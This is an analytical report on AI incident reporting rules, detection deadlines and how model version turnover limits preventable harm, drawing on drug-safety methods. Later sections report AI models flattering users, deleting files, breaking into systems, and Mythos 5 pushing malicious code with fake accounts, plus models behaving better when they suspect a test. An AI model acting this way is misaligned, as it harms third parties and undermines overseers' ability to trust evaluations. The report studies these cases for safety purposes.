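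The EU code of practice applies to providers of general-purpose AI models that choose to sign it, and OpenAI is a full signatory. According to The Next Web, the code gives a provider five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The limit is two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. The code sets these limits, while Article 55 of the AI Act only requires reports without undue delay. Nolan wrongly attributes the two-day and 15-day limits to Article 55.

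Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments to the Act have postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those rules apply, Article 73 will have little practical effect. It would usually not cover a general chatbot unless a company built the chatbot into a high-risk system.

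SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only the most advanced models and a narrow class of critical safety incidents. The list in SB 53, the California law, includes harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours instead of 15 days to alert an authority. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with SB 53, puts the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

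OpenAI announced voluntary targets for disclosing misalignment on 16 September 2026, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety staff then assign it to one of three tracks (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days (usually 8 calendar days), and those that need a minor investigation within 12 business days (usually 16 calendar days). Larger investigations take longer and have no stated limit.

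Fried and Sabin do not specify when the six or 12 days begin. If they begin when safety staff assign a case to a track, the time before that has no limit either. OpenAI can also delay publishing details for security or legal reasons, though it may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating.

The starting point of a reporting deadline matters because a company may need days to decide whether an event counts as an incident. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff first assess a possible incident, then investigate and contain it, and also check whether the law requires a report, but the document gives no number of days for these steps. If the time limit runs from the first complaint, this work uses up some of it. If it runs only from when staff conclude that a reportable incident has occurred, they can take weeks to decide and still meet a 72-hour deadline.

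### What the deadlines would have changed

This test of the rules assumes that all of them had been in force throughout and had covered every case. The next table divides each delay into the time before and after the company knew of the incident. Where the exact date is unknown, the table uses the best estimate from the evidence above.

| Case | Start to internal knowledge | Internal knowledge to remedy | Internal knowledge to public knowledge |
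|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 3 days | 2 days for the full remedy | At most 4 days |
| Claude, first fault | About 4 weeks | Probably a few days | Probably about a week |
| GPT-5.6 deletions | At most 6 days | At most 41 days | None, as users went public first |
| German wiki | About 28 days | About 1 day | About 75 days |
| Emotional dependence | Unknown | At least 5 months | Unknown |

A reporting deadline would have shortened the delay most in the wiki case, where most of the delay came after OpenAI probably knew about the posts. If OpenAI knew on 21 June, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 24 June and a 15-day rule by 6 July. If the report had been published immediately, the public would have learned of the posts 31 or 43 days after they began, instead of 103. Neither deadline would have shortened the 28 days between the start of the posts and 21 June.

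None of the legal rules clearly required a public report. The watchdog founder Tyler Johnston told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. The Next Web makes a similar point about the EU code, saying that posts on a dormant wiki are neither a serious cybersecurity breach nor a serious harm. OpenAI sent the European Commission a report on the wiki, but the Commission would not disclose when it arrived. Reports under the code go to authorities, so even a prompt one might not have warned the owners of other affected websites.

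OpenAI's new framework would cover the behaviour, but perhaps without a firm deadline. Its slowest track is mainly for complex cases involving third parties, and a third party owned the wiki. A first notice within six business days would have appeared around the end of June. But if OpenAI had waited to finish a larger investigation, the framework might have allowed the same 75-day delay.

Nearly all the delay in the first Claude fault came before Anthropic opened an incident. A deadline that starts when the company knows about a fault would have begun about four weeks too late to help. The legal rules would not have applied anyway, because poor answers alone do not trigger them.

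The public knew about the GPT-5.6 deletions before OpenAI acknowledged them. OpenAI's statement came four business days after the first known report, within the six-day target it later set. The rules would have done little about the remaining delay, because none of them specifies how many days a company has to fix a fault. A company could report within 72 hours, take six weeks to fix the problem and still comply.

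A company can act quickly without such a deadline. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o within two days of recognising the problem, before even a 72-hour limit would have expired.

For slow harms, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as knowing about an incident. OpenAI knew by May 2025 that emotional reliance was a concern, but a general concern is not a reportable incident. The link between a model and one person's death may become clear only when relatives read the conversations. If OpenAI first learned of Wan's death from her parents' lawsuit, the EU code's ten-day reporting period for deaths would have started 257 days after she died, by which time GPT-4o was no longer available in ChatGPT.

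Deadlines that start when a company learns of an incident can also discourage companies from looking for harms, because they don't have to report incidents they never discover. Drug law has the same weakness, since its 15-day limit starts when a manufacturer receives the information. Requiring every report to include the date of the first known occurrence as well as the date of discovery would reduce this problem. Regulators could then see which companies repeatedly take months to discover problems, even if they meet every filing deadline.

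The six incidents that OpenAI published with its framework show why both dates are useful. OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour in the previous six months, which would mean since mid-March 2026. But Fried and Sabin report that the earliest incident happened in October 2025. If both statements are accurate, OpenAI took at least four and a half months to notice that incident, and the public waited at least 320 days to hear of it. A target of six or 12 business days would apply only to the last part of that wait.

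## Calculating the deadline for detection

None of the reporting rules sets a deadline for a company to discover a harm. A provider can work out its own deadline from the half-life of its versions and the share of use it wants to protect. It can then use the number of users, the rarity of the harm and the reporting fraction to estimate how long detection will take, and check whether that meets the deadline.

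### How much time a provider has

The preventable share is the part of a version's total use that still lies ahead when a remedy takes effect. If use is at its peak on the day of release and has a half-life of h weeks, the decay formula gives this share for a remedy at total latency T:

preventable share = 2^(−T/h)

Solving for T gives the latest time at which a remedy can still protect a share s of the use:

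T = h × log₂(1/s)

The table applies this to the six-week half-life that Cawley reported from Vercel's data, and to half-lives of three and six months.

| Share of use to protect | Half-life 6 weeks | Half-life 3 months | Half-life 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 weeks | 13 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 80% | 1.9 weeks | 4.2 weeks | 8.4 weeks |
| 90% | 0.9 weeks | 2.0 weeks | 4.0 weeks |

A provider that wants to protect 80% of use instead of half has less than a third as long to detect a harm, because use is heaviest at the start.

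Detection gets only part of this time, because total latency also includes the wait for the first harm and the work on a remedy. Suppose a very popular model has a six-week half-life, its first harm occurs on day one, and the remedy takes a week. The provider has five weeks to detect the harm if it wants to protect half of the use, and six and a half days if it wants to protect 80%. It can't protect 90% even with instant detection, because the remedy alone takes longer than the 6.4 days allowed.

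The fixes for some recorded AI incidents would have met these deadlines. With a six-week half-life, 92% of a version's use would have remained when OpenAI fully reversed the flattering GPT-4o update, 61% when Anthropic fixed the first Claude fault, and at least half when OpenAI fixed the file deletions. A version with the same half-life would have about one three-millionth of its use left after 907 days, the median wait for a serious warning about the withdrawn Canadian drugs.

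### How long three reports take to arrive

Let U be the number of weekly users at release, p the rate of harm per user-week, and r the reporting fraction. In week s the version has U × 2^(−s/h) users. Adding up use from release to time t, and multiplying by p and r, gives

expected reports by time t = U × p × r × (h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

The term h / ln 2 is how long the version's total use would take at its starting level. For a six-week half-life it is 8.7 weeks, so a version that starts with 100 million weekly users will have about 866 million user-weeks in total. If a harm occurs once in 10 million user-weeks, the version will cause about 87 cases. At a reporting fraction of 6%, the median in Hazell and Shakir's review of drug reactions, people will report about five of them.

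If a provider needs k reports before it acts, and can expect R∞ over the version's whole life, then

preventable share when k reports are due = 1 − k / R∞

This holds because reports arrive in proportion to use. In the example, R∞ is 5.2, so when the expected number of reports reaches three, 58% of use (3/5.2) has occurred and 42% remains. By the full formula, this happens about 7.5 weeks after release. At a reporting fraction of 50%, which a provider might approach by searching conversations instead of waiting for complaints, the expected number reaches three after about 0.6 weeks, when 93% of use remains.

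A harm five times rarer, occurring once in 50 million user-weeks, would produce about one report over the version's whole life if 6% of cases are reported. Waiting longer doesn't help, because nearly all users have left that version by then.

Small differences in the reporting fraction matter a great deal near this limit. *Exploration of the Association Rules Mining Technique for the Signal Detection* simulates drug reports with a similar model, in which the number of reports depends on exposure, the event's background rate, the drug's relative risk and the probability of a report. Its reporting probabilities range from 1% to 9.5%, depending on the event's severity and how long the drug has been on sale. For the example harm that occurs once in 10 million user-weeks, the provider could expect three reports in 3.9 weeks if 9.5% of cases were reported, and in 8.6 weeks if 5.5% were. At 3% or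 below, it could not expect three reports at all.

The proportional reporting ratio usually requires at least three reports, but three are enough only for harms that would hardly ever happen without the model, such as an agent deleting a home directory. If a harm has a background rate, the provider must show that its rate is higher with the new version.

Detecting an increase over a harm's normal rate takes far more data. Suppose the normal rate is one harm in 10 million user-weeks and the new version doubles it. If 6% of harms are reported, the provider would expect only 5.2 reports at the normal rate over the version's life. A sequential test that ends at about five expected cases detects a doubling roughly 45% of the time. If 50% are reported, the seven expected cases that the test needs on average would accumulate in about a week and a half. A designer can repeat this calculation for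 other rates and thresholds with Sequential, Kulldorff and Silva's package for the statistical language R.

*Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends that analysts comparing observed cases with the expected number repeat the calculation with the observed cases multiplied by up to ten, to allow for under-reporting. A factor of ten is enough only if people report at least a tenth of cases. At a reporting rate of 6%, the factor would have to be about 17.

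### Three kinds of harm

Reports don't arrive the moment a harm occurs, and someone then has to analyse them and produce a remedy. If these steps take d weeks in all, the preventable share becomes

preventable share = (1 − k / R∞) × 2^(−d/h)

A harm that develops slowly adds its development time to d. The table shows the calculation for three harms, assuming 100 million weekly users at release, a six-week half-life, a reporting fraction of 6% and a minimum of three reports. The harm rates and delays are illustrative.

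| | Common fast harm | Rare sudden harm | Slow harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A coding agent deletes a user's files | A patient is badly hurt after advice to stop a medicine | Attackers exploit insecure code that the model wrote |
| Harm rate per user-week | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Use needed for three reports | 0.5 weeks | 7.5 weeks | 0.5 weeks |
| Development of the harm | None | None | 12 weeks |
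| Harm to report | Same day | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Analysis | 1 week | 1 week | 1 week |
| Remedy | 1 week | 1 week | 1 week |
| Total latency | 2.5 weeks | 11.5 weeks | 16.5 weeks |
| Preventable share | 75% | 27% | 15% |

Only the common fast harm meets the six-week deadline for protecting half of a model's use, and it misses the 1.9-week deadline for protecting 80%. Reports of this harm arrive within days, so to meet the shorter deadline the provider would have to cut the time for analysis and remedy from two weeks to about ten days.

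The delay between a rare harm and its report may be longer than the two weeks assumed here. In the six drug cases that Hashiguchi and colleagues studied, the shortest median delay between a reaction and its report was 99 days. With that delay, the preventable share of the rare sudden harm falls from 27% to 7%.

For the slow harm, the 12 weeks it takes to develop are alone enough to limit the preventable share to 25%, however good the monitoring is. A provider can protect half of the use from such a harm only if the half-life is at least 12 weeks. However, much of the damage has yet to occur when the remedy arrives. By then, attackers have exploited the insecure code from the first four and a half weeks of use, which accounts for about 41% of the eventual harm. Another 44% or so will come from insecure code that people already have but nobody has yet attacked. Fixing the model doesn't help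 these people, but warning them to check their code might.

Emotional dependence needs a different calculation because it builds up with use. Suppose it affects only people who have used the version for at least 12 weeks. A quarter of users stay that long, so the provider can expect 13 reports instead of 52, and the remedy arrives after about 18 weeks. By then only 12% of the version's use remains, but 48% of the harm is still to come, because none occurred in the first 12 weeks. Counting all of that remaining harm as preventable assumes that the remedy also helps people who are already partway to becoming dependent. For harms like this, the preventable share of use can greatly understate the value of a late remedy.

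### Which input matters most

The next table gives the preventable share for each harm when one input is changed at a time. "Later delays" are the total weeks for reporting, analysis and remedy, which were two for the fast harm and four for the others.

| Change | Common fast harm | Rare sudden harm | Slow harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 27% | 15% |
| Twice as many reports | 77% | 45% | 15% |
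| Half as many reports | 70% | 0% | 14% |
| One report is enough | 78% | 51% | 15% |
| Later delays halved | 84% | 34% | 19% |
| Later delays doubled | 59% | 17% | 9% |
| Half-life of 3 weeks | 56% | 0% | 2% |
| Half-life of 12 weeks | 87% | 56% | 39% |
| Half-life of 6 months | 94% | 78% | 64% |

Doubling the number of users, the harm rate or the reporting fraction has the same effect, because the formula multiplies the three together. For the rare harm, their product matters more than any delay. If the product halves, fewer than three reports arrive before the version is replaced. For the fast and slow harms, the product hardly matters, because three reports arrive quickly anyway.

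The half-life has the largest effect. A longer half-life gives the provider more time and more reports, because the version accumulates more use. With a six-month half-life, a remedy for even the slow harm can protect 64% of use. But a version that stays in use four times as long also causes about four times as many harms if nobody fixes it, so more people can be hurt even when a larger share of the harm is preventable. For the rare harm, the version with a six-week half-life causes about 87 cases without a remedy and about 64 if the remedy arrives on schedule. With a six-month half-life, the figures are about 375 and 83.

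For rare harms, a provider can gain the most by raising the reporting fraction. Raising it from 6% to 50% increases the preventable share for the rare sudden harm from 27% to 59%. If the provider finds cases by searching conversations, it may also avoid the two-week wait for a report, which would raise the share to 74%, almost the same as for the common fast harm. Searching works only for harms that are visible in conversations. For the common fast harm, the provider would gain more from faster analysis and a remedy prepared in advance.

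Acting on a single report instead of three also nearly doubles the preventable share for the rare harm, to 51%. This requires no new technology, but the provider will sometimes act on a report that is only a coincidence, so a single report is a better basis for adding a temporary filter than for withdrawing the model.

The same formula gives the rarest harm for which a provider can protect half of the use, given four weeks of later delays and a need for three reports:

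| Weekly users at release | Reporting fraction | Half-life | Rarest harm, per user-week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 6% | 6 weeks | 1 in 3.6 million |
| 100 million | 50% | 6 weeks | 1 in 30 million |
| 100 million | 6% | 6 months | 1 in 33 million |
| 1 million | 6% | 6 weeks | 1 in 36,000 |

A provider with a million users would therefore need to find most harms rarer than 1 in 36,000 before release, or by some means other than complaints. By the rule of three, about 110,000 clean test runs, each representing a typical week of one person's use, would rule out a harm more common than 1 in 36,000.

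### When the assumptions fail

Both formulas assume that everyone starts using a version on the day of its release. In practice, use builds up gradually. The open-weight model GLM 5.2, for example, took two weeks to enter the top models on Vercel's gateway. If use grows steadily from zero to 100 million weekly users over four weeks and then starts to halve, three reports of the rare harm are expected within 7.7 weeks, about the same as before. But 53% of use is still to come by then, compared with 42% if everyone starts on release day. A gradual launch therefore gives the provider more opportunity to prevent harm than the formulas imply, and providers can choose to launch this way.

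Use may also decline more slowly than the half-life implies. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* reports that teams quickly adopt new releases while keeping old defaults. Datadog sells monitoring software, but Vercel's data on old models also support this. In the earlier example, where 90% of peak use comes from customers with a half-life of six weeks and 10% from customers with a half-life of a year, a remedy for the rare harm arrives after about 11 weeks with 57% of use still ahead, instead of 27%. Most of that remaining use belongs to the customers who are slow to leave, so a provider should count it only if the remedy reaches them. A new filter on a hosted model would reach them, but a notice advising developers to upgrade might not.

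Risk can also fall over a version's lifetime instead of staying constant. If a harm mostly happens to people in their first week with a version, perhaps because they have not yet learned where it goes wrong, most of the harm will occur within days of launch. The preventable share of harm would then be close to zero, even though the preventable share of use might still be 75%.

Risk also varies between users, so an average rate per user-week can hide where the harm falls. OpenRouter classifies customers' API keys as human or agentic based on their behavior. In October 2026, agentic keys averaged 112 turns per conversation, compared with 6 for human keys, and used a tool in 80% of requests, compared with 1%. In November, agentic keys sent 79% of tokens but made only 21% of requests. A fault that deletes files can occur only where a model has tools, so the provider should measure exposure to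 it in tool-using requests. The provider should also use the half-life of that traffic, because customers who run agents may switch models much faster or slower than people who chat.

Reports can also mislead. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* links the number of drug reports to the number of people harmed. It assumes that people report each harmful episode at most once and that each reported episode really happened. Duplicate reports, wrong drug names and misdiagnoses break these assumptions. If half of the reported cases lead to two reports each, three reports of the rare harm are due after about four weeks instead of 7.5. The provider would seem to have detected the harm more than three weeks sooner, but the three reports would describe only two cases on average.

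The actual number of reports varies around the expected number. When the expected number reaches three, the chance that at least three reports have arrived is only 58%. In the example with 5.2 reports expected over the version's life, the chance of getting fewer than three in that time is 11%. For the harm that occurs once in 50 million user-weeks, it is 91%.

Chance can also bring enough reports when the expected number is slightly too low. For the rare harm with half as many reports, the table gives a preventable share of 0% because the provider needs three reports and can expect only 2.6. But at least three would arrive about 48% of the time, sometimes early, so the average preventable share would be about 11%. The formula is therefore too pessimistic just below the limit, and a provider should read 0% as "unlikely to detect in time".

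### Mean time to detection as a target

Engineers who run online services often measure the mean time to detection, the average time between the start of an incident and its discovery. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a July 2026 workshop, recommends that organisations design their monitoring to minimise this time. It also recommends that each organisation set targets in proportion to the system's risks, review them periodically, and decide in advance what happens when it misses one, such as an external audit.

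They give no target figure. They also summarise the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and none of the summaries contains one. The omission is partly reasonable because harms without a clear starting point may take longer to detect, as Sidhu and colleagues note. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which sorts AI failures into classes, found that detection took minutes to hours in one class and months in another. A single target would be too easy to meet for some harms and impossible for others. But a provider that knows its half-life can calculate a target for each kind of harm, as in the first table of this section.

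A target for the mean detection time has three weaknesses. The first is that it leaves out the time needed to respond after detection. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of failures in the systems that run AI models, separates the time from onset to detection, from detection to diagnosis, and from onset to mitigation. Only the last includes the remedy. A provider could halve its detection time and protect no more users if its engineers then took longer to agree on a fix. Even the time to mitigation starts at the onset of the incident, so a provider must add the time between the model's release and the onset to know how much of the model's period of use is left.

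Like the drug studies, the mean also leaves out harms that nobody found. In *Evaluation Blindness*, monitoring raised no alert in 19 of 36 public incidents (53%), and people discovered those 19 through audits, manual reviews or complaints. The incidents had documented harm and many were severe, so the figure may not apply to failures in general. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If a company calculates its mean only from incidents that triggered an alert, it can meet its target while missing a large share of the harm.

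Averaging delays is misleading because use declines exponentially. Suppose a model's use halves every six weeks, and two providers each have two harms to fix. The first provider fixes both after 12 weeks, when 25% of use is still to come. The second fixes one after a week and the other after 23 weeks, when 89% and 7% of use are still to come, an average of 48%. Both providers have a mean delay of 12 weeks, but the second protects almost twice as much use.

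A more useful target would state what share of severe harms must have a working remedy within a given time of release. For example, a provider with a six-week half-life might aim to fix 80% of the severe harms it eventually learns of within 1.9 weeks of release if they are common and fast, and within six weeks if they are rare and sudden. The provider would have to include harms it learns of only after a version is retired, because otherwise it could meet the target more easily by not looking for harms.

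The report form that Sidhu and colleagues propose would supply most of the data for such a target. Reporters enter the model's version and release date, as well as when the incident started, when someone detected it and when the system returned to normal. They mark each of the three incident dates as known, estimated or unknown. The total latency is the time from the release date to the return to normal, and the provider's usage records give the share of the model's use that was still to come at that point.

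Their advice on recalibrating alarms is harder to reconcile with short version lives. They suggest resetting detection thresholds at fixed intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after major changes such as model updates. With a six-week half-life, a threshold set wrongly at launch and corrected only at a quarterly review would be wrong for 78% of the version's use. For a provider that releases a new model every month or two, the reviews after each update matter most. Old versions also need attention. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* found that failures took longer to detect where traffic was low or alarm thresholds were too permissive. A version that most users have left has little traffic, and its alarms may still have thresholds from when it was popular.

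## What to do when a version is replaced before its harms are known

A provider may learn of a harm only after most users have stopped using the version that caused it. The finding can still protect people if the provider knows which version caused the harm and whether later versions have the same fault.

### Naming the version in a report

Biological medicines, which are made from living cells, raise the same problem. Batches of one product differ slightly, and a change in manufacturing can make a safe product harmful. Between 1998 and 2004, an unusual number of European patients on drugs that stimulate red blood cell production developed antibodies that stopped that production. The cause was a manufacturing change to one product, Eprex. Only three such products were on the market, yet identifying the one responsible was difficult and slow, according to *Biosimilars 101*, a guide for American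 cancer doctors.

EU law requires reports about biological medicines to identify the brand and the batch, as *Synthetic polypeptides using a biologic as a reference medicinal product* notes, but most reports lack the batch. Vermeer, Giezen and colleagues (2019), in *Identifiability of Biologicals in Adverse Drug Reaction Reports*, examined 49,003 European reports from January 2011 to June 2016. They could identify the product for 96.7% of the suspected medicines, but the batch for only 20.5%. Klein (2020), in *Poor traceability of biologicals in UK ADR reporting*, found that 38% of 6,108 electronic UK reports from 2009 to 2017 named the brand and 15% gave the batch. The European figure for products is probably higher than the UK figure for brands because 59% of the European reports went first to drug companies, which know their own products.

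Reports lack batch numbers because pharmacies and medical records often omit them, or because the person reporting can't see them or doesn't know they matter. Better recording seems to help. The share of suspected medicines with a batch number ranged from 1.8% for a fertility drug to 69.3% for immunoglobulins, which hospitals probably track more carefully because they come from donated blood. Adding missing information afterwards is much harder. When Vermeer and colleagues searched the free text of reports that lacked a product name, they raised the share of identified products only from 96.7% to 97.2%.

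A chatbot's name is like a drug's brand name, and its version is like the batch number. Suppose reports about chatbots included the version as rarely as European drug reports include the batch number. The harm that occurs once in 10 million user-weeks would still produce about five reports over the life of a version with 100 million users, but only one would include the version.

An AI provider can trace a complaint to the version involved because the conversation takes place on its computers. It can label every answer with a code identifying the weights, system instructions, safeguards and serving software in use at the time, and copy that code into any complaint. A relative, lawyer or journalist then needs to give only the account and the time of the conversation. If another company built the application, the complaint needs a second code for that company's instructions and filters. For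 agents, it should also list the tools and permissions the user had granted.

Public incident databases record much less. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares the fields of two of them, the AI Incident Database and the similar AIAAIC. Both record the developer, the company that deployed the system and the date, but neither has a field for the version. The AI Incident Database also lacks a field for the application's name, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). A researcher can sometimes work out the version from the date, but not when several versions were in use that day.

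Newer proposals would fix this. Sidhu and colleagues' draft form marks the model's name and version with an asterisk, which presumably means they are required. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that reports give the exact version of both the model and the system around it, and that developers keep a change log for each new version. For severe incidents, it also suggests giving investigators access to the same version in the same software environment, which would require providers to store old versions after they stop offering them.

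### When the successor inherits the harm

A finding that comes after a version has been replaced keeps most of its value if the successor has the same fault. Versions can share a fault because they were trained on the same data, such as web pages with outdated medical advice, or by the same methods, such as rewarding answers that users like, which can encourage flattery. The fault can also come from the product's design. A chatbot that is always available and remembers its users may encourage dependence whatever model it runs on.

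Other faults disappear when the version is replaced. The errors in serving software that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 were unrelated to the model's training, so Anthropic would have learned little about Sonnet 4.5 from them.

A late remedy is more valuable if later versions can inherit the fault. In the earlier example of insecure code, the remedy arrived 16.5 weeks after release, when 15% of the version's use remained. Suppose a successor with as many users and the same six-week half-life came out in week 12. It would be 4.5 weeks old when the remedy arrived, with 59% of its use still ahead, along with all the use of later versions. If there is an even chance that the successor inherited the fault, the remedy protects about 30% of the successor's use on average.

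Anthropic made one such late discovery in August 2026, when it was collecting old records for outside reviewers and found transcripts that an earlier search had missed. These included a January incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a security test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents as before and no others as serious.

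By August, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had succeeded the model. But *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes that summer's incidents partly to two faults that Anthropic had described in the safety reports of earlier models. These were motivated reasoning, in which a model convinces itself that a harmful step is acceptable, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Knowledge of an old model's behaviour was therefore relevant to the new ones, although it did not prevent the incidents.

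### Pooling data across versions

If several versions may share a harm, a provider can combine their data. Suppose it would normally expect half a case of the harm in each of four versions, and finds two in each. For a single version, the log likelihood ratio of the sequential test is 1.3, well below the critical value of 3.63. For the four together, with eight cases against an expected two, it is 5.1, so the combined test gives a signal.

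Adding up the cases from all versions can also hide a new harm. If the four versions had 0, 0, 1 and 5 cases, the total would be six where two were expected. The test ratio would be 2.6, too low for a signal, even though the newest version alone would have a ratio of 7.0. The provider should therefore run both tests and divide the acceptable false-alarm rate between them.

A better method is to fit one model to all the data, with a term for each version:

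expected cases in version v = Eᵥ × g × dᵥ

Here Eᵥ is the number of cases expected at the normal rate, g is the increase that all versions share, and dᵥ is the amount by which version v differs from the others. Versions with few data borrow from the rest. A simple way to estimate how far version v is above normal, after c cases, is

estimated increase = (c + w × g) / (Eᵥ + w)

The weight w is larger the more alike past versions were. Suppose the earlier versions had four times the normal rate of cases and w is 0.5. If a new version has had no cases when 0.1 would be normal, its estimated rate is 3.3 times the normal rate. The provider would treat it as probably harmful from the first day instead of assuming it starts with a clean record. If the version later has one case when two would be normal, the estimate falls to 1.2.

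Statisticians call such models hierarchical. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* includes HiBayES, a tool that fits them to the results of AI tests. Using them on harm reports would require the version codes described above, because a case with no recorded version can count towards g but not towards any dᵥ.

### Replaying an old failure on new models

Pooling only works once people have used the new version. A provider can find out sooner whether a new model repeats an old model's failure by testing it in the same situation. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects incidents partly as starting points for such tests.

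The most thorough published replay comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was enabled and the usual safeguards against hacking were disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found no resulting harm.

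In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) first replayed that run. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools. Mythos 5 attacked every time, even with all 16. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs, but when they asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. A provider that tested for this fault only by asking questions would have missed it.

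They then built 100 similar scenarios and tested eight models on them. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Anthropic model | Share of runs | OpenAI model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | | |
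| Opus 5.5 | 0% | | |

Anthropic's newer models look far safer, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the scenario was a test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave badly in real use, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause.

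Suppose Mythos 5.1 is as dangerous as Mythos 5, attacking in 60% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. To attack in only 0.3% of runs overall, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of them. That is possible, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, but the rate is high enough that some real improvement seems likely, though its size is unknown.

In Anthropic's audits, awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

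A failed replay is a good reason to delay a release or add a safeguard, even if the model attacked because it believed nobody could be hurt. GPT-6 Astra may have done so, since it stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning invented results. But its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and Mythos 5 had also described its real victim as simulated. A clean replay is only weak evidence that the fault has gone.

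The models' stated reasons for not attacking also matter. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be impractical. GPT-5.5's score of 0% is therefore weak evidence of how a more capable successor with the same inclinations would behave.

A provider can make replays more convincing by building them from real conversations, which look less like tests, and by checking the results against live use. After release, the rate of confirmed harms in ordinary traffic should fall about as much as the replays predicted. If it doesn't, the model probably behaved differently in the replays because it recognized them as tests.

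### Following users instead of versions

Counting cases by model version is misleading for harms that build up over months. Suppose emotional dependence appears only after 12 weeks of use, and a provider replaces its model every eight weeks. People who started using the first version when it was released would begin to show signs in week 13, while using the second. An analyst who counted cases by version would blame the second version alone, although both contributed.

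Alternatively, the analyst can follow each person from their first use of the product and record how many weeks they spend on each version. The analyst can then compare people by their total weeks of use, with a term for each version as before. Replacing the model doesn't end the study, and may even help it if some versions add more risk per week than others.

Such a study needs many people. If 0.2% of light users and 0.3% of heavy users develop a problem within six months, groups of 10,000 would have 20 and 30 cases, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 100,000 people in each group, the counts would be 200 and 300, a difference more than four times its usual random variation.

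Heavy users may also have been lonelier before they started using the product. To separate cause from effect, a provider could randomly choose some consenting users to receive a feature meant to reduce dependence, such as reminders to take a break, and follow both them and the consenting users who don't receive it. It would also have to contact people who stop using the product, since the worst affected may be among them.

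### Ways of gaining time

A provider can also limit how many people use a version before its harms are known through a staged release, which gives the version to a small share of users first. Suppose 1 million of 100 million users get it for two weeks. If the version harms 1 in 10,000 users a week, it harms about 200 people instead of 20,000, and at a reporting fraction of 6% the provider can expect 12 reports. But it can expect three reports only for harms that affect at least 1 in 40,000 users a week, or about 1 in 330,000 if it finds half of all cases instead of 6%. If the provider chooses the first users at random, it can compare them with people on the old version during the same weeks, which removes most of the effect of publicity.

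OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a 13-day restricted preview. Such a preview helps find common faults while few people are exposed. The first known report of deleted files came only after general release, which isn't surprising. If 10,000 people had used the preview and the fault occurred once in a million user-weeks, the expected number of cases during the preview would have been about 0.02.

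Limits on early use restrict what people can do with the new version, not who can have it. For example, a provider could deny the new version full access to users' computers for the first month. This would prevent file deletions during that month, but the provider would not learn how often they happen, so the provider should lift the limit in stages.

Developers can roll back to the old version if they have kept it available. OpenAI did this to undo the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, and it took about a day. But the old version may lack later safety improvements. OpenAI's October 2025 update reduced poor answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, so rolling it back would make such answers about three to five times as common.

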